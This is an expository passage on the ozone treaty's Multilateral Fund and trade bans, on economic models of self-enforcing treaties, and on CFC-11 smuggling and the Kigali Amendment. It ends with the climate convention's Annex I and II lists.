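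Seven Article 5 countries and seven other parties sat on the Executive Committee, which set the fund's policies and approved projects costing more than 500,000 dollars. Each group chose its own members, and the chair alternated between the groups every year. Finland chaired the first committee, with Mexico as vice-chair. The World Bank, UNEP and the UN Development Programme would carry out the work under the committee's supervision. Several delegations in Nairobi had feared that ozone would be a low priority in an existing development bank.

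The committee and the full meeting of the parties tried to decide by consensus. If that failed, a proposal on the fund needed two thirds of all votes, including majorities of both the Article 5 countries and the other countries voting. On the committee, a proposal backed by all seven recipients still needed the votes of four of the seven donors. This double-majority rule prevented donors from redirecting the fund against the wishes of most recipients, and recipients from voting themselves more money on their own.

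The London meeting also applied this rule to changes in the treaty's limits. Parties could tighten the schedule for a chemical already under control by "adjustment", which bound every party six months after official notice, including those that had voted against it. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed a two-thirds vote, and the countries in favour had to account for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. That gave the big consumers a veto and developing countries almost no protection. The new rule replaced the consumption test with majorities of both developed and developing countries. DeSombre notes that this made it easier to set policy without the consent of some important actors.

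*The clause on finance and technology.* The new Article 5 stated that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the promised finance and technology transfer. Other environmental treaties contain similar general acknowledgements, but the parties to this one added a procedure. An Article 5 country that had taken all practicable steps could notify the treaty's secretariat that it could not meet a limit because the help was inadequate. The next meeting of the parties would decide what to do, by the double-majority vote if necessary. Until it decided, no one could start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

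The clause gave recipients a formal way to respond if the money did not arrive, though it did not automatically release them from their limits. The nuclear treaty gave non-nuclear states nothing comparable when they thought the nuclear powers had broken their disarmament promise. The Montreal parties also had to review the delivery of finance and technology by 1995 and revise developing countries' schedule if necessary.

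Developing countries got less than they wanted on technology transfer. At the London meeting, one delegation asked for technology free of charge. Another developing country's delegate objected that rich countries were writing laws to stop the transfer of ozone-destroying technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe alternatives. The new Article 10A required each party to take "every practicable step" to ensure that the best substitutes reached Article 5 countries quickly and under "fair and most favourable conditions". Private companies owned much of the technology, and the article did not force them to share it.

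The Multilateral Fund partly made up for this because it covered the cost of patents and royalties. Part XI of the law of the sea convention would have obliged mining companies to offer their technology to a competitor, whereas under the London terms a factory in a poor country could buy a licence and rich governments would pay for it. This was far easier for the companies to accept.

### The first budget and the accession of China and India

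The parties set up an interim fund for 1991 to 1993 in *Decision II/8*, with the same committee and voting rules, so that they could begin paying before governments ratified the amendment. The tighter CFC schedule was an adjustment, so it would bind existing parties without ratification. If there had been no interim fund, developing countries could have had the new duties well before the new money. The amendment entered into force only on 10 August 1992, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993).

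The interim fund had a three-year budget of 160 million dollars. Some delegations had proposed dividing the cost according to each country's use of the chemicals in 1986, which would have based contributions on past pollution. The parties instead used the UN's budget scale, which mainly reflects national income, and capped each country's share at 25%.

| Contributor | Share | Pledge per year (million dollars) |
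|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.0% | 13.3 |
| Japan | 13.4% | 7.1 |
| Soviet Union | 11.8% | 6.3 |
| West Germany | 9.5% | 5.1 |
| France | 7.4% | 3.9 |
| Britain | 5.7% | 3.1 |
| All others | 27.2% | 14.5 |

The "others" included five developing countries: Bahrain, Malta, Panama, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They did not qualify for Article 5 treatment, so they had to contribute, though only about 220,000 dollars a year in total. Governments could count bilateral aid for up to a fifth of their contribution.

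The parties agreed to add as much as 80 million dollars to the fund "when more countries become Parties". Accounts of the negotiation usually describe this as 40 million each for China and India, though the fund's terms name neither country. When she opened the meeting, British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher made a similar conditional offer of at least 9 million dollars, rising to 15 million if other major consumers joined.

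Both countries responded on the last day. India's delegate said that the 1987 text had discriminated against developing countries, that the amended text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate said he would recommend ratification. Some doubts remained. During the meeting, a country outside the treaty had pointed out that the fund would last only until 1993 and that the technology article was not yet settled.

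China acceded on 14 June 1991. The parties welcomed the news when they met in Nairobi the following week, the British government told Parliament (Hansard, 1991). They also raised the interim fund by 40 million dollars, to 200 million, in *Decision III/22*. India acceded on 19 June 1992, and the fund's total for the three years eventually reached 240 million, the full amount the parties had foreseen in London.

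In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties made the fund permanent and moved up the end of CFC use in industrial countries from 2000 to 1996. Developing countries kept the London dates until the 1995 review, so the gap between the two groups grew from ten years to fourteen. One of the opening speakers, quoted in UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties*, complained that a great many countries had not paid their contributions and that some were trying to change the fund's structure. He said this worried developing countries because the parties were discussing faster cuts at the same time.

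## Economic models of who joins a treaty, 1990 to 2003

China and India joined the ozone treaty after its parties had promised money and tightened the ban on trade with outsiders. In the same years, economists were building models of why countries join treaties and whether payments and trade bans can bring in more members. The models start from the fact that no world government can force a state to sign or keep a treaty. A treaty therefore lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing.

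Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, set two conditions for cooperation among a group of countries. It must be profitable, so that each member is better off than with no agreement, and stable, so that no member gains by leaving while still benefiting from the others' efforts. Groups that meet both conditions exist, but they usually include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, reached a similar result with two other models, in which treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

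### How many countries stay in

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) gives the simplest version of the argument. Each country chooses whether to act, for example by giving up a chemical. Acting costs the country c and gives every country, including itself, a benefit b that is smaller than c. Suppose there are ten identical countries, c is 10 and b is 3. A country that acts alone pays 10 to get 3, so none does. If all ten acted, each would pay 10 and get 30.

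If some countries form a treaty, the members choose together what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. One member's action costs 10 and is worth 3 to every member. With three members, each action would bring the group 9 at a cost of 10, so none of them acts. With four members, each action brings the group 12, so they all act, and each ends up with 4 × 3 − 10 = 2.

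Membership then stops at four:

- If one of the four leaves, the other three stop acting. The leaver gets 0 instead of 2, so it stays.
- If a fifth country joins, it gets 5 × 3 − 10 = 5. Outside, it gets 4 × 3 = 12 for nothing, so it stays out.

The reasoning is the same for other numbers. Members start to act once their number multiplied by b is at least c. Beyond that point a newcomer pays c and adds only b to its own benefit, so it does better outside. A stable treaty therefore has k* members, where

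k* = the smallest whole number not below c/b.

In the example c/b is 3.33, so k* is 4. Changing b while keeping c at 10 changes the size of the treaty and what it achieves.

| Benefit b | Members out of ten | World gain with the treaty | World gain if all ten acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

In a model with ten countries, all ten join only when there is little to gain from cooperating. Barrett gave an extreme case in which 150 countries can sustain full cooperation, but each pays 149 to get 150, a net gain of 1.

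Another version of the model lets each country choose how much to cut, at a cost that rises as it cuts more. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a worked example with ten countries, three of which join. Each member earns 4,600 and each of the seven outsiders earns 6,200. An outsider that joined as the fourth member would earn only 5,600. World benefits rise from 38,000 without a treaty to 57,200 with one, but full cooperation would bring 200,000. Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a treaty can attract any number of countries, from none to all, but large treaties again appear only where cooperation adds little.

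Every country would rather be outside a working treaty than in it, because outsiders do better than members. The model does not determine which countries join, but if the ten countries in the first example decide one after another, the first six refuse and the last four have to join.

### Why harsher threats do not help

Ten countries might try a tougher rule, under which once one country stops acting, all the others stop for good. In theory, that threat can keep any number of countries cooperating if they care enough about the future. Barrett objected that governments can always renegotiate.

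Suppose one of the ten countries cheats for a year and must then make amends by acting alone for a year while the other nine do nothing. Each of the nine would get 3 that year, but 20 if they forgave the cheat at once. They would therefore forgive, and the cheat can predict this. With four countries, the other three would each get 3 by punishing and 2 by forgiving, so they would punish. With five, the other four would each get 3 by punishing and 5 by forgiving, so the limit is again four.

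Political scientists were then arguing over whether treaties need penalties. Abram and Antonia Chayes held that states mostly keep their promises because international law requires it. George Downs and colleagues replied that states keep them because they promise so little. Barrett's main model assumes that every member complies fully, yet few states join, because customary law obliges states to keep the treaties they sign but not to sign them. He added that a treaty strong enough to stop members leaving can also stop them cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left.

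### The participation condition

An outsider's decision comes down to a short comparison if the other countries will carry on acting whatever it does. If it joins, it pays c, gets b from its own action and receives any payment T that the members offer. If it stays out, it loses S in trade. The benefit of the others' action drops out, as before, so it joins if

b + T + S ≥ c.

The fifth country in the example has b = 3 and c = 10, so payments and avoided trade losses must total at least 7 for it to join. The four members need no such help, because their treaty collapses if one of them leaves. The leaver would save 10 but lose 12, of which 9 comes from the other three members' action and 3 from its own.

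In *Environment and Statecraft*, first published in 2003, Barrett (2005) turned this into advice for negotiators. Drawing on more than three hundred treaties, he argued that a treaty has to change what is in a country's interest as well as set out what the country must do.

### Paying a country to join

The four members could offer the fifth country the 7 it needs to join. Its action is worth 3 to each of them, so each could pay 1.75 and still gain. But the payment removes the threat that held the four together, which was that the treaty would collapse if one of them left. If one payer now leaves, the remaining four countries, including the one paid to join, are enough to keep the treaty going, and the leaver gets 12 without contributing.

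Suppose instead that the four are rich and the fifth is a poor country with so many urgent problems that it puts no value on the benefit (b = 0). The payment must then cover its whole cost of 10. The rich countries together still gain 12 from its action, so each pays 2.5, gains 3 and is 0.5 better off.

| | Fifth country is like the others (b = 3) | Fifth country is poor (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment it needs | 7 | 10 |
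| Each payer's result before the deal | 2 | 2 |
| Each payer's result with the deal | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Result for a payer that then leaves | 12 | 0 |

The poor country costs more to bring in, but the agreement is stable. If a rich country leaves, the other three would together get only 9 from any action that costs 10, whether they take it themselves or pay the poor country to take it. All action then stops, and the country that left gets nothing. The poor country cannot make up the difference, because it would never pay for action of its own. The four could pay any number of other poor countries on the same terms, and still none of the four would gain by leaving.

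In "International Cooperation for Sale" (2001), Barrett made inequality of this kind the key to larger treaties. Fujita replied in *A comment on "International Cooperation for Sale"* (2006) that the solution needs a condition that usually does not hold. Later models suggest that the type of inequality matters. In *Can international environmental cooperation be bought?* (2010), Fuentes-Albero and Rubio found that payments change little if countries differ only in the cost of cutting pollution, but buy more cooperation as the gap widens if countries differ in how much the pollution harms them. Finus and McGinty showed in *The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (2015) that, with payments, a very uneven spread of benefits and costs can make a treaty that includes all countries stable.

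Even so, each rich country would rather the others paid. If the poor country's cost were 6 instead of 10, two payers would be enough to make the deal worthwhile, and the other two could refuse and still benefit. Barrett thought this had happened with ozone. He argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999) that the payments shifted the problem from getting industrial countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay for cuts elsewhere. Finus (2004), in *Modesty pays*, criticised several models of the 1990s, including Barrett's, for leaving out free-riding among donors.

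Donors therefore have to bind themselves. Carraro and Siniscalco found that payments could enlarge a treaty, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. In *Side Payments in World Politics*, Kapstein (2025) likewise argued that side payments in general work only if the promise to pay is credible.

The timing of payments can partly make up for donors' inability to commit in advance. The 2019 paper *Financial Transfers* compared paying a country once it has invested in cutting emissions with paying it once its emissions have fallen. Donors who cannot commit get the most cooperation by paying at the investment stage, but they spend less if they pay for results. Donors who can commit get the most cooperation and also spend less by promising to pay for results.

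A country that can be paid for its restraint without joining the treaty has less reason to sign, which supports the view of most delegations in Nairobi in 1989 that only parties should receive money.

### When a trade ban is a credible threat

In the same period, economists began to study trade penalties as a way to hold environmental treaties together. Bård Harstad, in slides for the European Association of Environmental and Resource Economists (EAERE, 2025), traced the idea to papers from 1994 to 1997 and earlier.

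In the example of ten identical countries, suppose every member refuses to trade with outsiders and each refusal costs an outsider 1. With four members, a fifth country would gain 3 + 4 = 7 by joining, which is less than the cost of 10, so it stays out. With seven members, the next country would gain 3 + 7 = 10 and joins, and the countries after it have still more reason to join. Once eight are in, no country gains by leaving. The same ten countries could therefore end up with four members or ten, depending on whether enough of them move together.

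Barrett compared this to a coordination game, in which each player wants to do what most of the others do. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) concluded that linking trade to such a problem can at best produce a coordination game. A clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it can help them past the tipping point. Most treaties end up with more parties than that clause requires, which Barrett took as a sign that it usually serves to coordinate states rather than to deter free-riding.

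A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, because they lose customers and suppliers. Say the members together lose 4 by cutting off one outsider. If that were the ban's only effect, they would do better to drop it, and the outsider would ignore the threat. But suppose that without the ban, factories would move to the outsider and undo 6 of the treaty's benefit to the members. The members then lose 4 by imposing the ban but keep 6, so they would impose it. Barrett thought the ozone treaty's trade ban was credible mainly for this reason. This movement of factories, called leakage, makes it more tempting to stay out, but it also gives the members a motive to punish countries that do.

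Barrett used a trade dispute to illustrate that a threat that works never has to be carried out. The United States put tariffs on imported steel in 2002, and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, to start in December 2003, less than a year before a US presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the retaliatory tariffs were due to start.

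The results for environmental treaties are more mixed. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in the damage they suffer. The threat of an embargo sometimes holds together a global agreement that would otherwise fall apart, but in other cases it is unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive.

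The scope of a ban also matters. The ozone ban covered a few chemicals and a list of products containing them. Making nearly anything causes greenhouse gas emissions, however, and Barrett considered it virtually impossible to calculate the emissions behind each traded good.

Payments and penalties can substitute for each other in the participation condition, but they affect the poor country very differently. Take the country with b = 0 and c = 10. A payment of 10 leaves it no worse off than before the treaty existed. A trade loss of 10 also makes it join, but it then bears the whole cost of solving a problem it does not care about. Donors pay less when they apply more pressure, so they have a reason to prefer threats. Barrett argued that penalties are acceptable only against free-riders, countries that want the benefit but leave others to pay for it, and that the ozone payments helped make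 the ozone sanctions fair.

### Assumptions behind the models

The condition is easy to apply only if everyone knows the costs. If the poor country's true cost is 10 but it persuades the donors that it is 12, the donors' gain disappears. If the donors insist that it is 8, the country stays out. The delegates in Nairobi faced this difficulty when several governments asked for country studies before agreeing to a fund.

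Members must also be able to see which countries comply. Otherwise, a country might take the payment, keep its old factories running and escape the trade ban. The threat that the treaty will collapse would not deter it either, because the other members would not know it had stopped complying.

The models also assume that the benefit reaches everyone. If a treaty could keep the benefit for its members, the fifth country would get 5 inside and 0 outside, so it would join, and so would the other five. A treaty can't limit the benefits of protecting the ozone layer or the climate to its members, but it can limit money, technology and access to markets, which is why negotiators attach these to membership.

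Finally, b is smaller than c for every country in the basic model, but Barrett did not think this was true of ozone. He argued that every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did, because the benefits were so large compared with the cost. The remaining tasks were to make a ban attractive to poorer countries and to keep production from moving to states outside the treaty.

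## How the ozone bargain worked in practice, 1991 to 2026

The Montreal Protocol had 60 parties in June 1990, when governments agreed to create its fund, and 170 in September 1999, according to DeSombre. In September 2009 East Timor became the 196th, making the protocol and its parent convention the first UN treaties ratified by every member state. South Sudan and the State of Palestine have since joined, bringing the total to 198.

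Governments must ratify each amendment separately, so a party to the treaty could avoid its newer limits for years. By September 1999, only 136 parties had accepted the London Amendment of 1990, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 and 24 the Montreal Amendment of 1997. By July 2026, every amendment except the newest had 197 ratifications, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

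### The end of CFC production

The ten-year grace period ended in July 1999. Article 5 countries then had to follow the schedule agreed in London, from a freeze that year to an end to CFC use in 2010. In 2000, DeSombre still considered it an open question whether the largest producers among them would comply.

China closed its last ordinary CFC plants in July 2007 and India followed in August 2008, both ahead of the 2010 deadline for developing countries. Some smaller users missed individual steps. Nigeria and Libya, for instance, exceeded their limits after the freeze and agreed plans with the other parties to get back under them. By 2010 legal CFC production had stopped nearly everywhere, apart from small exemptions, mostly for asthma inhalers. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

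Most rich countries stopped producing CFCs before they had to, but after the Soviet collapse Russia missed the 1996 deadline for industrial countries. It ended production only in late 2000, after foreign donors had paid to close its factories.

### How donors and recipients behaved in the first decade

Money reached developing countries slowly. Duval (1999), in *The Future of the Montreal Protocol*, reported that donors had pledged 393 million dollars for 1991 to 1994 but had paid only 216 million by October 1994. The fund had disbursed 25 million of that, partly because projects took a long time to approve. India threatened to leave the treaty unless donors honoured their pledges.

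Donors' payments later rose to about 88% of what they owed for 1991 to 1995. Russia and other former Soviet states accounted for much of the lasting shortfall. The United States argued that contributions were not a legal obligation, while Duval thought that a country that failed to pay would breach the London Amendment.

The fund's Executive Committee was stricter than many had expected. At its third meeting it rejected all the work programmes the World Bank and the UN agencies submitted, because they were confusing and overlapped. By early 1999 the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects, which it expected to end the use of 119,000 tonnes of chemicals, weighted by the harm they do to ozone. Factories had carried out about a third of the planned cuts. edie's 1999 news report *Developing countries begin freeze on CFCs* put total payments at about 900 million dollars, to more than 110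 countries.

Recipients could also exploit the rules, because the fund would pay to convert even factories they had built during the grace period. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one plant that made halons, ozone-depleting chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building others. That year its planners also aimed for a 30% increase in refrigerators that used CFCs, according to Duval, and the government said it could not meet its commitments without more money.

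The committee responded by requiring applicants to show that their total use of a chemical would fall, and it refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995. DeSombre credits the committee's independence with preventing the worst abuses. But as an Article 5 country's output grew, it could demand more money to stop production. By 1999 China made 90% of the world's halons, and Malaysia was saying it would delay its CFC phase-out until more money was available.

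Over the fund's life, from 1991 to 2026, donors agreed to new contributions of roughly 5.2 billion dollars, or about 145 million a year. Some of that money remains unpaid or unspent.

### Why almost every country joined

DeSombre considers the fund decisive. By DeSombre's account, the only major CFC-using developing countries in the treaty before the parties created the fund were Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela. China joined a year after the London meeting and India a year after that. DeSombre also lists Brazil as joining in 1992, but Brazil acceded in March 1990, three months before the parties agreed on the fund, so at least one large developing country joined before it had a firm promise of money.

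The timing is weaker evidence for payments than it looks, because the London meeting also tightened the ban on trade with non-parties. Taiwan is a useful test of what the ban could do without payments. It could not join the treaty or draw on the fund, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it exported large quantities of electronics and other manufactured goods. Its government still followed the industrial countries' schedule, which qualified it for the exemption for non-parties that complied. South Korea, another exporter of electrical goods, joined in February 1992, the year before the ban on products containing CFCs took effect.

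But the ban's effect depended on the large producers joining. DeSombre points out that if China and India had stayed out, they could have supplied other non-parties, and a separate trading bloc might have formed around them. A small importer would then have lost little by staying out too. The two explanations therefore fit together. China and India had the least to fear from the ban and most needed to be paid to join, and once they had joined, a country without its own CFC plants had almost nowhere else to buy the chemicals.

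*Why Cooperate?* (Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg, 2003) tested whether countries influenced each other's decisions to ratify. Its statistical model treated ratification as a yes-or-no choice that could depend on the choices of a country's trading partners, with more weight for partners it traded with more. The study found little evidence of such influence.

Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates on which countries ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate how each new member affected other countries' incentive to join. In the model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Ratifications come sooner than they otherwise would if each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, and later if it makes free-riding easier. The estimates suggested that new members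 made joining more attractive.

Wagner's result is more informative because it uses the dates when countries joined, not just whether they did. It fits the trade ban better than the payments, because a ban hurts an outsider more with each country that joins, whereas an Article 5 country would receive much the same payment however many others had signed. But the result cannot show how many countries would have joined without the fund, because nearly all developing countries became eligible for payments and exposed to the ban at about the same time, which leaves no comparison group.

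*Substitutes and producers.* DeSombre shows that most substitutes for CFCs did not already exist, contrary to another common explanation, that existing substitutes made CFCs cheap to give up. DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped looking for new ones around 1980 and began again only in 1986, when governments were negotiating limits. By 1988 DuPont and the telephone company AT&T had announced competitively priced alternatives for electronics and food packaging. Many other substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, and companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed a market.

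Taxes then made ozone-depleting chemicals more expensive relative to their substitutes. The United States began taxing them in 1990 at 1.37 dollars a pound, adjusted for how much ozone each one destroys. By 1995 the rate was 5.35 dollars, and many of the chemicals cost three times what they would have without the tax. Falling substitute prices therefore help to explain why countries complied and why later members found joining easier, but they do not explain the decisions of 1987 to 1992 very well.

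The small number of producers mattered more at the start, because several of them expected to sell the replacements. Much of the fund's money also went back to firms in donor countries, which sold equipment, chemicals and expertise to the converting factories. Governments could therefore negotiate with an industry that stood to gain, which is one reason DeSombre doubts the ozone treaty is a good model for other problems.

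### Smuggling and the return of CFC-11

The grace period created a supply of legal CFCs in some countries just as others were banning them. By the mid-1990s smugglers were bringing large quantities into the United States and Europe. In some American ports CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods, and industry estimates put the black market's share of CFCs in use at up to 20%. Much of the illegal supply probably came from Russia.

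The demand for smuggled CFCs came mostly from car owners. Converting a car's air conditioner to a new coolant cost between 200 and 800 dollars, so a garage with cheap smuggled CFCs could undercut its competitors and still make up to 2,000 dollars on a canister. Smugglers labelled new CFCs as recycled, because recycled CFCs were legal, or declared that a shipment was only passing through and then unloaded it. DeSombre expected the trade to shrink as old cars left the road, and argued that the benefit of faster cuts under the tax outweighed the harm from smuggling. In 1997 the parties agreed to license imports and exports.

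A more serious breach came after the phase-out was supposed to be complete. Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, analysed air samples from monitoring stations around the world. The concentration of CFC-11, a chemical once used to make insulating foam, fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain a sudden rise, so someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

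Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced much of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They combined frequent measurements from one station in South Korea and one in Japan with models of how winds carry gases to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly because of increases in the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder.

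The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies making foam with CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund had approved 150 million dollars to close China's CFC factories. Those factories closed, but the payment did not stop others from opening illegally.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal plants. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that annual global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their average for 2008 to 2012. In a companion study, Park and colleagues found a matching drop in eastern China. No country had imposed trade penalties on China, so publicity and pressure from other parties seem to have been enough.

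The parties still depend on countries' own reports of their production, and many regions have no monitoring station close enough to check the figures. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed new stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on terms for the host countries. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reported that potential hosts worried about legal liability and control of their data.

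Illegal trade has been just as hard to settle. The campaign group EIA regretted in *An urgent need to reduce emissions* that the 2025 meeting had produced no formal outcome on the subject, and the 2026 meeting also ended without agreement. The parties did penalize North Korea in 2025 by suspending its right to trade in HCFCs, the weaker ozone-depleting chemicals that had replaced CFCs in many uses. IISD noted that they had never suspended a party's trade rights before.

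### The Kigali Amendment

Manufacturers replaced both CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016, global HFC use was growing by 10% to 15% a year. That October, the parties met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFC use. They split the developing countries into two groups for the first time, mainly because several hot countries said they did not yet have air conditioners that worked well with other coolants.

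| Group | Members | Baseline years | First limit | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial countries | United States, European Union, Japan, Russia and others | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Article 5, Group 1 | China, Brazil, South Africa and most other developing countries | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| Article 5, Group 2 | Bahrain, India, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

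Russia and four other former Soviet states began with a smaller cut, 5% in 2020. Each baseline also includes an allowance for HCFCs, which countries were phasing out at the same time. Developing countries measure their cuts from years after the agreement, so they can raise their limits by using more HFCs in those years. The 1987 terms had the same weakness.

Group 2 shows how little the treaty's classes reflect wealth. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were on the fund's first list of contributors, but both later became Article 5 countries and, as members of Group 2, now have the latest deadlines of all. No rule has moved countries out of Article 5 as they grew rich. China is still an Article 5 country, and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* lists 49 contributors for 2024 to 2026, including Tajikistan but not China.

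Countries have joined the Kigali Amendment quickly. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) lists 175 ratifications among the 198 parties to the Montreal Protocol as of October 2026. China and India ratified in 2021 and the United States in 2022. The ban on HFC trade with countries that have not ratified starts in 2033, so most members joined long before it could hurt them, though the prospect of the ban may have influenced them.

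Almost all parties have met their first targets under the Kigali Amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. Developing countries' use began to fall in 2023, a year before the first group of them had to freeze it. The secretariat projects that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050.

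HFC-23 is an exception among HFCs. Factories release it when they make a common HCFC, and carbon markets once paid them to destroy it. Measured emissions remain well above what countries report. The 2026 meeting asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged parties to share data voluntarily.

### The fund's budget in 2026

The parties adopted the fund's largest budget so far, 965 million dollars, for 2024 to 2026. Only 525.6 million of this was new money, and nearly all the rest came from earlier contributions and other funds still available. The United States was to contribute the largest share of the new money, 22% or 38.5 million dollars a year, followed by Japan with 23.8 million and Germany with 18.1 million.

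An expert panel that advises the parties then estimated how much money developing countries would need for 2027 to 2029 to end HCFC use by 2030 and keep to the HFC limits. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) puts the panel's latest figure at between 1.23 and 1.69 billion dollars. Donors disputed the method at a preparatory meeting in Bangkok in July. The panel had counted cuts from each country's baseline instead of its actual use, and had assumed that the 19 Article 5 countries still outside the Kigali Amendment would all ratify. Australia and the United States said the previous budget had far exceeded what recipients needed. China, Indonesia, Türkiye and Lebanon wanted the fund to match the panel's estimate.

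On 7 November 2026, the parties agreed on 695 million dollars, with 360 million in new contributions and 335 million carried over. New contributions fell by almost a third from the previous period, and the total is between 41% and 57% of the panel's estimate. The Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate, while many delegates told the meeting that it did not reflect what they would need, EcoPortal reported.

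Donors can reasonably argue from the carried-over money that the fund had more than it could spend. But spending can also be slow because projects are late, and the countries with late projects will still need the money. The panel expects them to need another 1.1 to 1.3 billion dollars in 2030 to 2032, when India and the rest of Group 2 must make their first cuts.

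## Climate duties for a fixed list of rich countries, 1992 to 2009

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) at the Rio conference in June 1992. Developing countries wanted money and lighter duties, as they had in the ozone talks. The climate convention used two lists of named countries in place of the ozone treaty's measurable test and fixed delay, and it set no date by which unlisted countries would have to do more.

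### What the 1992 convention required

Article 3.1 made CBDR part of a treaty. Parties should protect the climate "in accordance with their common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead.

The United Nations climate convention gives every party some general duties, such as counting its emissions and running a programme to limit them. Countries on the first list, Annex I, also had to adopt policies "with the aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels, but this was not a binding limit. The original list had 35 states, made up of the 24 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich market economies, and 11 countries of the former Soviet bloc.

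Annex II listed only the OECD members, which had to pay developing countries the "agreed full costs" of reporting and the "agreed full incremental costs" of measures against climate change. The convention did not specify the total amount or how to divide the bill.

Under Article 4.7 of the climate convention, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation" of rich countries' promises on finance and technology. The ozone treaty had a similar clause and a procedure for using it, which the climate convention lacked. Since developing countries had no emission limits to suspend, the clause mainly gave them an argument for refusing limits until more money arrived.

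A country could move onto Annex I only with its own agreement, so the convention had no way to require a country to join the list as it became richer. Mexico joined the OECD in 1994 and South Korea in 1996, but both stayed off Annex I. Turkey, which was on both Annex I and Annex II, spent years asking to leave them, and in 2002 the other parties removed it from Annex II.

### Past emissions and ability to pay

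The wording of Article 3.1 left room for two arguments about why rich countries should do more. The first is based on history, since governments noted in the preamble, reproduced in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, that developed countries had produced the largest share of past and current emissions. The second is based on capacity, with the countries that have the most money and technology doing the most, whatever caused the problem.

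Countries can owe very different amounts depending on whether a cost is divided by past emissions or by income. Suppose two countries with equal populations must share a cost of 10 billion dollars. The first industrialised early and has emitted 8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but its income is now only 5,000 dollars per person. The second grew rich from gas in recent decades, has emitted 2 billion tonnes and has an income of 60,000 dollars per person.

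| Way of sharing the cost | Early industrialiser pays | Gas exporter pays |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past emissions | 8.0 billion | 2.0 billion |
| In proportion to income | 0.8 billion | 9.2 billion |

Critics of the historical argument say that people who burned coal in 1880 could not have known the harm, and that their descendants did not choose it. Supporters answer that the descendants inherited the resulting wealth, and that about half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels has entered the air since 1990, when governments already knew the danger. The capacity argument does not depend on blame, but it gives a rich country with clean electricity the same duty as an equally rich one that burns coal.

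The lists did not closely match either historical responsibility or ability to pay. Ukraine, with a large industrial past but a low income, was in Annex I, while wealthy Qatar and Singapore were outside it. Historical responsibility is also not a permanent reason to exempt today's developing countries. The news site Carbon Brief estimated in 2024 that China's total emissions since 1850 had overtaken those of the European Union.

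### The Berlin Mandate and the Senate's answer

In 1995 the parties met in Berlin and concluded that the convention's aim for rich countries was too weak. They agreed to negotiate numerical limits for Annex I countries by 1997. Developing countries refused binding limits of their own. According to India Water Portal's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change COP-1*, they argued that rich countries bore the historical responsibility and that poorer ones had less money and more urgent needs. The resulting decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for countries outside Annex I.

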